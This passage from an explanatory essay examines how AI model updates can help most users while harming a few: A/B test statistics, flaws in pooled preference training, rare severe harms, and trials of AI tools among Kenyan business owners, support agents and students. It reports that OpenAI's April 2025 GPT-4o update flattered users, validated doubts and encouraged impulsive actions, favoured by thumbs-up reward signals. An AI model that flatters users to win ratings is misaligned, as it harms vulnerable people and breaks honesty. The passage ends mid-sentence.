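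A method called CUPED reduces noise without changing the average effect. It measures how far each user's activity before the experiment was from the average, multiplies that difference by a constant, and subtracts the result from the user's outcome. Random assignment keeps this from biasing the comparison. If the correlation between earlier activity and the outcome is 0.7, the variance falls by 0.7², or 49%, so the test needs only about half as many users. CUPED can't help with new users, who have no earlier activity.

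### Training on pooled preferences

Developers use the same kinds of votes to train models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a *reward model* that predicts which answer they will prefer. The developer then trains the AI model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The standard reward model is a Bradley–Terry model with one score per answer, so it treats everyone's votes as if they came from a single person.

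*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows how this can lead to a choice that is bad on average. For 70% of people, a new answer is better than the existing one by 1 unit. For the other 30%, it is worse by M units. Each person chooses the new answer with probability 1/(1 + e^−u), where u is how much better it is for them. The 70% therefore choose it 73% of the time, so their votes alone give it 51% of the total. The table shows what happens as M grows.

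| Loss to the 30% (M) | Average benefit of the new answer | Its share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.4 | 59% |
| 3 | −0.2 | 53% |
| 10 | −2.3 | 51% |
| 100 | −29.3 | 51% |

However much the 30% dislike the new answer, they can only vote against it every time. The new answer still gets at least 51% of the votes, so the reward model always gives it the higher score.

In this example, training follows the majority at the expense of the average. With more than two answers, it can also go against the majority. The reward model then ranks answers roughly by how often each wins against all the others, a voting rule called the *Borda count*. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people prefer red to green and green to blue, and three prefer blue to red and red to green. Red wins 7 pairwise comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so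 training favours red even though three of the five people like blue best. Without green, blue would win by three votes to two, so the result depends on which other answers the developer includes. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) shows with another example that the Borda count doesn't always find the answer with the greatest total benefit.

Training can then produce a model that strongly favours the majority's choice, even when the vote was divided. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives an example in which 60% of people prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with caveats. Direct answers get the higher reward, so a model that maximises the reward will give them nearly every time, rather than 60% of the time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls this "preference collapse".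 Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point, which should weaken the effect.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that anyone who claims to serve people with diverse preferences must state whose preferences define success. Proposed remedies differ on this. Aouad and colleagues want to maximise the average benefit. Their method changes the formula used to fit the reward model so that it depends on which answer in each pair gets a majority of votes. In tests with simulated people, this reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. Their proof assumes that preferences are symmetric around their mean, in which case the majority and the average favour the same answer. Preferences in the 70/30 example are not symmetric, and the method would still choose the new answer because it gets at least 51%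 of the vote.

*Nash learning from human feedback* is closer to majority rule. It looks for a model that no permitted alternative would beat in more than half of comparisons. In the colour example, it would choose blue. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how far each method can fall below the best possible average benefit. They score benefits from 0 to 1 and assume that people choose the better answer more reliably when the difference is larger. If people choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99% of the time, Nash learning achieves at least 39% of the best possible average. No method can guarantee more from one comparison per person, because a few people who care a lot and many who care a little can produce the same votes as a population with no strong feelings. RLHF can do much worse, and for some ways of choosing which answers to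 compare, it has no guaranteed minimum. These are worst cases, so they don't show how much benefit real models lose.

A third approach is to group people by their traits or past choices and fit a reward model for each group. If a product could recognise the 30% in the earlier example, it could give them the old answer and everyone else the new one, and nobody would be worse off. This assumes that people's choices show what is good for them. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that truthfulness was the quality people most often asked for, yet they sometimes chose the answer with more errors. A model tailored to those choices could raise its win rate with these users while giving them less accurate answers.

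## Rare and severe harms

An update can also help nearly everyone and still lower the average outcome. Suppose 99.9% of users gain 1 point and 0.1% lose 2,000 points, perhaps because the new model gives dangerous advice to a few people in a crisis. The median effect is +1, but the average effect is 0.999 − 2, or about −1.

An A/B test can easily miss severe losses. For simplicity, suppose everyone would have the same outcome with the old model, so a user's outcome with the new model shows how the update affected that user. If the update severely harms one user in 1,000, a test that gives the new model to 1,000 users has a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of including no severe case.

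| Severe cases among 1,000 users | Chance | Measured average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | +1 |
| 1 | 37% | −1 |
| 2 | 18% | −3 |
| 3 or more | 8% | −5 or lower |

The test is unbiased, since over many repetitions the measured effects would average −1. But a developer normally runs a test only once, and a developer who launches whenever the measured average is positive would launch this update 37% of the time. If the developer tests five equally harmful candidates on 1,000 users each, there is a 90% chance that at least one looks beneficial.

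A confidence interval does not reveal this risk, because the developer calculates its width from the spread of the sample. If all 1,000 users in the sample gain exactly 1 point, there is no spread and the interval runs from +1 to +1. But the true standard deviation of the effects is 63 points, so an average over 1,000 users has a standard error, or typical sampling error, of 63/√1,000 ≈ 2 points, twice the size of the effect itself.

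The next table keeps the average effect at about −1 and varies how rare and how bad the severe losses are.

| Severe loss | Frequency | Chance that 1,000 users include no case | Users needed for a standard error of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 in 100 | under 0.01% | 6,400 |
| 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 64,000 |
| 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 640,000 |

A harm that is ten times rarer and ten times worse lowers the average outcome by the same amount, but the developer needs ten times as many users to measure that effect with the same precision.

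### Heavy tails

Real losses range from a wasted minute to a death. Their distribution may have a *heavy tail*, meaning that rare extreme values contribute much of the total. Wealth has a heavy tail, unlike height, because one billionaire in a crowd of 1,000 can own more than everyone else combined, while the tallest person hardly affects the average height.

Suppose an update gives every user a benefit of 2.5 points and a loss of at least 1 point, and the losses are heavy-tailed. The share of users who lose more than x points is 1/x^1.5, so 35% lose more than 2 points, 3% lose more than 10 and 0.1% lose more than 100. The worst 1% of losses make up 22% of the total loss. The average loss is 3 points, so the average net effect is −0.5, but 75% of users are better off and the median net effect is +0.9.

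Averages from such a distribution converge slowly as the sample grows. A sample of 1,000 users can be expected to include one loss above 100 points, which alone moves the sample's average by at least 100/1,000 = 0.1 points. A sample of 8,000 can be expected to include one loss above 400 points, which moves the average by at least 400/8,000 = 0.05 points. Halving the typical error therefore takes eight times as many users, instead of the usual four, and cutting it to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many, instead of 100.

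Tests also tend to understate the average loss. In this example, about two-thirds of large tests would do so, because most samples contain too few extreme cases and a few contain far too many. Trimming extreme values would make the estimate more stable, but it would remove the losses that matter most.

If losses have a maximum, the usual rate of improvement eventually returns. With a maximum of 10,000 points, that would take around a million users, because only one user in a million loses that much. The exponent of 1.5 is invented, and a developer would need to observe many severe cases to estimate the real one.

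### How large a test has to be

A developer may settle for showing that a harm is rarer than some limit. If the harm affects a share q of users, the chance of seeing no case among n randomly chosen users is (1 − q)^n, or roughly e^(−qn). This is 5% when qn = 3. A developer who sees no cases among n users can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that

frequency of the harm < 3/n.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. To rule out a harm that affects 1 user in 1,000, the developer needs 3,000 users without a case, and to rule out one that affects 1 in a million, it needs 3 million.

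In the opening example, if a test of 1,000 users finds no severe cases, their true frequency could still be as high as 0.3%, which would make the average effect −5. The average is positive only if fewer than 1 user in 2,001 is a severe case, so the developer would need to test about 6,000 users without finding one to show that the update helps on average. This calculation also requires knowing that a severe case means a loss of 2,000 points, which the developer can't learn from a test without severe cases.

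The rule also assumes that the test users are a random sample of everyone who will get the update, that the harm appears before the test ends, and that someone recognises every case. If reviewers recognise only half of the cases, the test needs twice as many users. Timing could be a particular problem for chatbots. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on chatbots and mental health, describes a minority of users who seem to drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, so a five-day test might end before such a crisis begins.

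The rule of three suits harms that never happen with the old model. Mental health crises happen whichever model people use, and to people who use none, so the developer has to detect a difference between two rates. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. By the rule of thumb that Larsen and colleagues use for A/B tests, each group would need about 34,000 users to detect a doubling of that rate and about 2.4 million to detect a 10% increase in it. ChatGPT has enough users for the larger test, but most other products don't.

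About half of all random samples of 1,000 ChatGPT users would include nobody with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Developers can avoid part of this problem by testing the model on difficult cases instead of waiting for them to occur. OpenAI ran its models on more than 1,000 challenging conversations about mental health, and automated graders judged that 92% of the answers from an updated GPT-5 met the company's standards, compared with 27% for the previous version. That difference is easy to measure, but it applies only to answers in conversations chosen for their difficulty. Estimating how many users the update spared from harm would also require knowing how often such conversations occur and how often a bad answer leads to harm.

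### The worst-off average

The *worst-off average* is the mean individual effect among the worst-affected 1%, 5% or other stated share of users. Financial analysts call the same measure of investment losses *conditional value at risk*. In the opening example, the worst-affected 1% consists of the 0.1% of users who lose 2,000 points and 0.9% who gain 1, so their average effect is (0.1 × −2,000 + 0.9 × 1)/1, or about −199 points. The next table compares this example with the earlier one in which 90% of users lose 1 point and 10% gain 20.

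| Users included | 0.1% lose 2,000, the rest gain 1 | 90% lose 1, the rest gain 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-affected 1% | −199 | −1 |
| Worst-affected 10% | −19 | −1 |
| Everyone | −1 | +1.1 |
| Share made worse off | 0.1% | 90% |

The share of users made worse off is 900 times as high in the second example as in the first, but the first has more severe losses, as measured by the average for the worst-off users.

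As with the median effect, an A/B test can't identify the worst-off average. *Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2023) illustrates this with outcomes that follow the same bell curve under both options, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The test data would look the same whether the change affects nobody or turns every person's score into its opposite, so that +1 becomes −1. The average effect among the worst-off 10% is 0 in the first case and −3.5 in the second.

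Analysts can use users' recorded traits to set an upper limit on the average effect among the worst-affected 10% of users, because no other group of that size can have a lower average. If a tenth of users write in a particular language, and the A/B test shows an average effect of −3 points among them, the worst-affected 10% of all users must lose at least 3 points on average. Kallus proves that the tightest such limit comes from ranking users by the average effect among people with the same traits and averaging over the lowest 10%.

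It is much harder to show that the losses are no worse than that. Within the language group, some users may have gained while others lost 50 points. If nobody's effect is more than b points below the average for people with the same traits, the worst-off average is at most b points below the limit, but a developer rarely has grounds for choosing b. Kallus also derives a limit on the gap that needs no such assumption:

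gap ≤ (standard deviation under the old model + standard deviation under the new one)/(2 × share of users included),

where the standard deviations describe how much outcomes vary around the averages for users' traits. Dividing by the share makes this limit loosest for the smallest groups. In the opening example, with no recorded traits, the worst-off 1% could have an average effect as low as −3,163 by this formula, when the true figure is −199. If the sample happened to include no severe case, the developer would put in standard deviations of zero and wrongly conclude that even the worst-off 1% gained a point.

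Kallus tried the method on the French job-counselling experiment, in which switching from private to public counselling had an estimated average effect of 1.2 percentage points (90% confidence interval −0.35 to 2.8). Using traits such as age, education, work experience and region, Kallus found with 90% confidence that the average effect was negative in a group containing 56% of the people. This doesn't mean that the switch hurt 56% of people, since at most half can lose when the average effect on a yes/no outcome is positive. The group presumably includes many people whom the switch didn't affect.

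The same method found no significant risk when it used only four traits (age, dropping out of school, African origin and living in the Paris region). A developer who finds no badly affected group may therefore have recorded the wrong traits. This is a serious weakness for rare harms, because a chatbot company may not know which users are vulnerable to a crisis, and estimates for very small groups are the least precise.

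A developer can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that an update harmed users it actually helped. Suppose an update helps every group of users by exactly 1 point, and the estimate for each group has random error with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest tenth of the estimates will average about −2.5 because they have the most negative errors. When Kallus averaged the lowest predictions this way, the results were far too pessimistic and the confidence intervals far too narrow. The paper's main method corrects for this.

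### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a faulty update that passed its A/B test is the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. OpenAI gives its account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI had already updated its personality and helpfulness several times. OpenAI trained each update with several *reward signals*, or sources of scores for the model's answers.

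For this update, OpenAI combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI notes can favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The resulting model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

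OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, though none of those it used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. Its safety tests covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide, but the ones that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users. OpenAI then ran an A/B test with a small number of users and looked at aggregate metrics: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. These suggested that people liked the new model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds that OpenAI had A/B tested a handful of candidates. According to four employees, users preferred the winner's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

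Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, but employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. OpenAI chose to rely on the metrics over the testers' impressions.

OpenAI released the update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In the later account, the company says the launch was "the wrong call" and promises to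 block future launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good.

The aggregate results were thus favourable despite a serious fault, and a larger test would probably not have revealed it. Flattery can itself raise ratings and return visits, so a test with a million users might only have measured the same increase more precisely. Data from a different chatbot suggest that this problem extends to severe cases. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied feedback on Anthropic's chatbot Claude and looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, take over their moral judgments or lead them to act against their own values. These conversations got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them. The share was below average when users appeared to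 have acted against their own values, and these users often expressed regret.

The GPT-4o case doesn't show how the update's effects varied between users. OpenAI didn't publish the distribution of user outcomes, the size of the A/B test, or the size of the improvements it found. Most users may have liked the model, or a minority of enthusiasts may have raised the averages. Nobody outside the company can tell how many people came to serious harm. The complaints that followed came from users whom Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as OpenAI's most vocal. The version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged, so harms from flattery during those months didn't necessarily come from the update.

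When OpenAI later decided to retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, the possible losers were again a tiny minority. The company said 0.1% of users still used the model every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. Some protested that the newer GPT-5.2 was cold by comparison. If every daily GPT-4o user lost 100 points on a wellbeing scale, the average over all users would fall by only 0.1 points. These users are easy to find in the company's records, unlike people at risk of a crisis, so OpenAI could have studied the effect on this group separately.

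### How common severe cases are

Several groups have since measured how often severe cases occur, though they counted different things. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT conversations showed signs of distress. Sharma and colleagues used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched doctors' notes on 215,712 mental health patients at an American medical centre for chatbot use that had worsened psychosis. The notes dated from December 2022 to April 2026. According to Neuroscience News, a Danish team screened the records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness and identified 38 whom chatbot use appeared to have harmed.

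| Source | What it counts | Frequency | Out of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | Users active in a week |
| OpenAI | Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | Users active in a week |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs | 0.076% | Conversations |
| Sharma and colleagues | Signs that a user adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% | Conversations |
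| Sharma and colleagues | Signs that a user acted against their own values | 0.018% | Conversations |
| Bergson and colleagues | Psychosis that chatbot use worsened | 0.013% | Mental health patients |
| Neuroscience News | Apparent harm from chatbot use | 0.07% | Patients with mental illness |

Bergson and colleagues write that their figure converges with OpenAI's estimates, which include 0.01% of messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two percentages are hard to compare because one is a share of patients over more than three years and the other is a share of messages, so their similarity may well be a coincidence.

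Converting a share of conversations into a share of users is just as hard. In the Claude study, roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs, according to Anthropic's summary. If every user had 100 conversations, 7.7% of users could have had one such conversation each, or 0.077% could have had 100 each. Sharma and colleagues assessed each conversation separately, so they can't tell which is closer to the truth. The risk also depends heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software.

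Rare conditions are also hard to detect accurately, as OpenAI points out. If 1 user in 10,000 has a condition, a detector that catches 99% of real cases and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 other users will flag about 1,099 people in every million. Only 99 of them have the condition, so the measured frequency is about 11 times the true frequency. If an update then doubled the number of real cases, the measured frequency would rise by only 9%.

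Doctors' records include only patients who sought care and whose clinicians wrote down that a chatbot was involved. Journalists find other cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Those reports show that severe cases happen, but can't be used to estimate how often.

### What a model or an update caused

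OpenAI's 0.07% and 0.15% describe how common certain signs are among users. A person with psychosis may talk to a chatbot about it without the chatbot having made anything worse, and some of the users who showed these signs may have been helped. Hill and Valentino-DeVries calculate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time would be 560,000 people. This is not a count of people harmed. The number harmed could even be higher, since a chatbot might do lasting damage to people who show no signs that week.

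The other studies come closer to measuring harm but don't establish its cause. In the American records, 24 of the 28 cases date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but many more people were using chatbots by then, and doctors may have become more likely to ask about them. Bergson and colleagues judged that chatbot use had amplified existing symptoms in 18 patients and set off new ones in three, but they say their design cannot establish causation. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, concludes that the existing evidence can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

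Heavy use is an equally ambiguous sign. A study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found worse outcomes among people who used ChatGPT for longer each day, but explicitly reported this as only a correlation. Lonely or distressed people may use ChatGPT more.

Trends over time don't isolate the effect of an update either. In the feedback data on Claude, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to the new models, because it was spread over several months and the people giving feedback may have changed or become more willing to discuss personal problems.

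A developer needs an A/B test that records crises to find out what an update causes. Because these harms are so rare, the test also puts a fairly tight limit on the share of users harmed, which can't exceed the crisis rate under the new model. If the weekly rate fell from 0.07% to 0.06%, the update would have prevented more crises than it caused, and it could have caused a crisis in at most 0.06% of users. Among 800 million users, that is between zero and 480,000 people.

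## What trials of AI tools show about winners and losers

The strongest evidence that one AI tool can help some users and hurt others comes from an experiment in Kenya, described in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Management Science). Researchers randomly gave some small-business owners an assistant powered by OpenAI's GPT-4. The assistant had no detectable average effect on revenues and profits. But owners whose businesses were doing badly at the start did nearly 10% worse because of it, while those whose businesses were doing well may have gained over 15%.

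The 2024 working paper *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, describes a trial with 640 business owners recruited through Facebook advertisements. The median owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. About half of the owners could ask an AI assistant questions over WhatsApp as often as they liked. The rest received a standard business guide, but only one of the 640 owners mentioned the guide when describing later changes to their business, so the comparison group in effect had no help. The researchers surveyed the owners four times over two months about revenue and profit and combined the answers into an index. The effects below are in standard deviations of that index.

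| Owners | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 |
| Below-median performance before the trial | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Above-median performance before the trial | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 |

The loss among low performers is better established than the gain among high performers, because the interval for the gain includes zero. The publisher's summary of MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* omits the journal's "may have" when it reports the 15% gain. The overall average also depends on a few very successful businesses. It is +0.05 if the researchers cap extreme values at the 99th percentile, but −0.01 if they cap them at the 95th.

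Some of the findings changed between versions.

| Version | Low performers | High performers | Proposed reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 working paper | roughly −10% | just over +20% | Low performers asked for help with harder tasks |
| 2024 working paper | about −8% | just over +15% | The two groups followed different advice |
| Journal article | nearly −10% | possibly over +15% | The two groups followed different advice |

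The change in explanation matters more. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2023), in the first working paper of the same name, blamed the difficulty of the tasks that low performers brought to the assistant. In the 2024 version, low and high performers' questions look similar. A model trained to tell the two groups apart by their questions was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. The advice was also similar, and owners received an average of about 24 suggestions each.

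Low and high performers acted on different advice. Among low performers, 39% of those without the assistant reported discounts or advertising, and the share was 12 percentage points higher among those with it. Such changes reduce profits if they don't bring in enough customers. High performers more often described changes that suited their business, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in an internet café. This analysis was exploratory, and owners were not randomly assigned to follow particular suggestions, so it doesn't prove that the discounts caused the losses.

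We also can't tell from the trial how many owners lost. The next table shows three invented examples that produce the journal's two subgroup averages, taken as exactly −10% and +15%.

| Low performers | High performers | Share of all owners worse off |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth lose 70%, the rest gain 5% | All gain 15% | 10% |
| All lose 10% | All gain 15% | 50% |
| All lose 10% | A fifth gain 95%, the rest lose 5% | 90% |

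Usage records rule out the bottom row. Of the 322 owners with access to the assistant, 47 never sent it a message. If the assistant had no effect on those 47, it hurt at most 85% of the 322.

Otis and colleagues also compared the full distributions of results and concluded that a handful of outliers did not cause the average loss among low performers. This comparison doesn't show which owners lost, because an overall shift can come from many small losses or from a few owners falling from the top of the group to the bottom. In another analysis, they used machine learning to predict who would benefit. The average effect was −0.27 standard deviations (−0.43 to −0.12) for the half of owners with the lowest predictions and +0.35 (0.14 to 0.56) for the other half. The assistant therefore very probably hurt some owners and helped others, but these figures are again averages over hundreds of people.

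### Customer-support agents

In customer support, the least skilled workers have gained most. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. Agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in speed and quality, while the most experienced and most skilled became slightly faster but did slightly worse work. An earlier version (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) put the gain at 34% for novice and low-skilled workers and found suggestive evidence that the assistant passed on the best agents' practices, which would explain why the best agents had little to gain.

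No group of agents became slower on average, so the study gives no sign that most agents lost speed, though some individuals may have. Top agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly, so whether they were worse off depends on how much weight one gives to each.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports larger losses at the top in a randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. The experiment ran for four weeks in early 2024 and included 5,940 agents who had been in the job for less than a year. About half received an assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. They could send, edit or ignore its suggestions. Access raised customers' ratings by an average of 0.042 stars on a five-star scale (standard error 0.018), but made no detectable difference to whether customers came back with the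 same problem within three days.

The researchers then divided agents into fifths by their average rating in the four weeks before the test.

| Agents, by earlier rating | Change in ratings of agents given the assistant | Estimated effect of access |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | +0.80 | +0.81 |
| Second fifth | +0.26 | +0.19 |
| Middle fifth | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| Fourth fifth | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Highest fifth | −0.16 | −0.28 |

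All of these estimates are statistically significant except the one for the fourth fifth. For the lowest fifth, the 95% interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.93.

As in the study of radiologists, part of the pattern may be regression to the mean. Agents who were in the lowest fifth because of an unlucky month would have improved without the assistant, and agents who were in the highest fifth because of a lucky month would have slipped back. Comparing agents who had the assistant with agents from the same fifth who did not would remove this effect. Ni and colleagues' regression model lets the effect of access vary between fifths, but it has no separate trend for the control agents in each fifth. Its estimates are close to the raw changes in the middle column, as one would expect if much of the regression to the mean remained.

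Other measures are better evidence of a loss among the top agents, because the researchers did not use them to sort the agents. In the highest fifth, the share of customers who returned with the same problem rose by 0.9 percentage points. When these agents used the assistant, they also spent more time in other chats and replied more slowly later in a conversation. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted the routines of agents who were already good at handling several customers at once. They found no sign that these agents relied on the assistant too much, since the agents used it in only 18% of chats, compared with 39% for the lowest fifth.

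Even if the estimates are right, they don't show how many agents were worse off. About 18% of agents with access never used the assistant. A further check found no significant effect on such agents, so the share made worse off was probably no higher than 82%.

### Students

For students, the main outcome is usually how they perform without the tool. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Some could use ChatGPT or another AI tool, while a control group could not. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, the control group scored 56.3% and the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later, the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead.

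The first test had only five questions, so the average gain was about 0.36 of a question per student. A student's score can rise only by whole questions. If the estimate is accurate and AI lowered nobody's score, it raised the scores of at most about 36% of students. For AI to have raised most students' scores, it must also have lowered some others'.

In other learning trials, students who used AI scored lower on average. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) cites a trial in which students who had studied with ChatGPT scored 57.5% on a surprise test 45 days later, against 68.5% for those who had not. The Turkish pupils described earlier also did worse in their exam after practising with an ordinary chatbot.

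One proposed explanation is that the effect depends on how students use AI. Contractor and Reyes found that gains lasted among students who used it as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. But only 9% of AI users, probably about seven people, had it write for them.

In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026) randomly gave two-thirds of 318 university students access to GPT while they studied either game theory or Python programming. Nobody had access during the exam. Students who attempted problems before asking for help, or who checked and corrected the AI's answers, scored higher than the control group. Those who copied its answers did not significantly improve, and in some cases did worse.

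The students chose how to use the AI, so copying may not have hurt those who did it. Suppose access has no effect on anyone's exam score. Half of the students are well prepared, would score 10 and check the AI's answers. The other half would score 4 and copy the answers. The control group has the same mixture and averages 7. Compared with that average, the checkers appear to gain 3 points and the copiers appear to lose 3. Yi and colleagues therefore describe their results as associations.

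Comparisons by traits that the researchers measured beforehand don't have this problem. Yi and colleagues compared students by prior knowledge and by university ranking in each of the two courses. In all four comparisons, the stronger students appeared to gain more from AI. None of the differences was statistically significant, and Yi and colleagues call them exploratory. They were largest in the Python course, where the control group had 27 students. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, by contrast, less educated participants gained more from AI, which narrowed the gap between them and more educated participants but didn't close it.

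*Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, October 2026) also found the largest gains among the lowest-scoring students. The study covered a first-year economics course at a British university. For the second half of the course, the lecturer used AI to make podcasts, lists of common questions and study guides, and a teaching assistant known to the students checked them before release. The first half had no such materials, and neither half had them the year before. Each year had 85 students, and each half of the course counted for 50 marks in the same exam.

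| Average mark out of 50 | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the course | 35.87 | 34.26 | −1.61 |
| Second half (AI materials in 2024/25) | 34.12 | 34.85 | +0.73 |

The difference between the two changes, 2.34 marks, is the estimated average effect. Most of it comes from the fall in the half without AI materials. The study was not randomised, so the estimate assumes that marks in the half with AI materials would have fallen just as much without them. Students might also have moved revision time to that half, which would produce the same pattern without any extra learning. Dang and Nguyen looked for signs of this and found none, but they couldn't rule it out.

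About three-quarters of the average gain came from the bottom fifth of marks, where the estimated effect was 8.9 marks. From the 30th percentile upwards, marks hardly differed from what the comparison predicted. The bottom fifths in the two years contain different students, and individual gains and losses may have cancelled out, as in any comparison of percentiles, so these results don't show that the materials helped a minority and did nothing for everyone else.

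The share of students who scored below 30 marks was 24.7 percentage points lower than the comparison predicted. If the comparison is valid, at least 24.7% of students did better because of the materials, so at most about 75% can have done worse.

Dang and Nguyen propose that AI favours stronger users when people have to sort good output from bad themselves, and weaker users when someone else has already sorted it. This fits the Kenyan owners, who had to choose among two dozen suggestions, and the economics students, who received checked materials. But no group of students received the same materials unchecked, so the student study doesn't test this explanation. The explanation also doesn't account for a loss among Alibaba's best agents, who should have been able to reject poor suggestions.

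### How reliable the subgroup results are

Estimates for subgroups are less precise than estimates for the whole sample. If a trial has two equally large subgroups, the standard error of each subgroup's average effect is about 1.4 times that of the overall effect, and the standard error of the difference between the subgroups is twice that of the overall effect. Detecting a difference between subgroups therefore takes about four times as many participants as detecting an average effect of the same size. The Kenyan results are close to this twofold ratio, with standard errors of about 0.06 for the overall effect and 0.11 for the gap between low and high performers.

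Researchers can also find differences by chance if they test enough subgroups. Someone who runs ten independent tests where no real difference exists has a 40% chance of finding at least one that is significant at the 5% level. In the Kenya trial, Otis and colleagues registered in advance that they would compare low and high performers, which makes the difference they found more credible than one found by searching the data afterwards. They also registered splits by gender and by earlier use of ChatGPT, and neither showed a difference. But the estimated gap between low and high performers fell from 0.27 standard deviations in the 2024 working paper to just over 0.20 in the journal article.

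A few people's results can also determine whether an effect looks convincing. In the economics course, the average effect is no longer statistically significant once Dang and Nguyen remove the three to five students (depending on how they calculate standard errors) with the lowest second-half marks in the earlier year. The fall in the share of students below 30 marks remains significant after they remove eight. Very low marks affect an average heavily, but a count of students below 30 treats a mark of 15 the same as a mark of 29.

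Users can be badly wrong about whether they are better off, so asking them is an unreliable way to avoid using subgroups. Lobentanzer reviews a trial by the AI evaluator METR in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. They expected AI to make them 24% faster. It made them 19% slower, but afterwards they believed it had saved them 20% of their time. In a separate study of 252 doctors, 86.5% thought an AI note-taker had reduced the time they spent on documentation, but there was no overall link between the reductions they perceived and those in the records. Most users could therefore report in a survey that they had gained when most had lost. Coding agents have improved a great deal since the METR trial, so it does not show how current tools affect programmers' speed.

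### From access to updates

These trials mostly compare people who have an AI tool with people who don't, rather than users of a new model with users of an old one. People can usually ignore a new tool. About 15% of the Kenyan owners with access never used the assistant, and about 30% of the American students who were allowed to use AI did not. But when a developer replaces a model and withdraws the old one, everyone who keeps using the product gets the new one, including people who would have turned it down. An update could therefore hurt any share of active users, because all of them use the new model.

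Two trials that each compare a version of an AI tool with no AI can also both find a benefit and miss that the update was harmful. Suppose an old tool and a new one each go through such a trial, with the following true effects.

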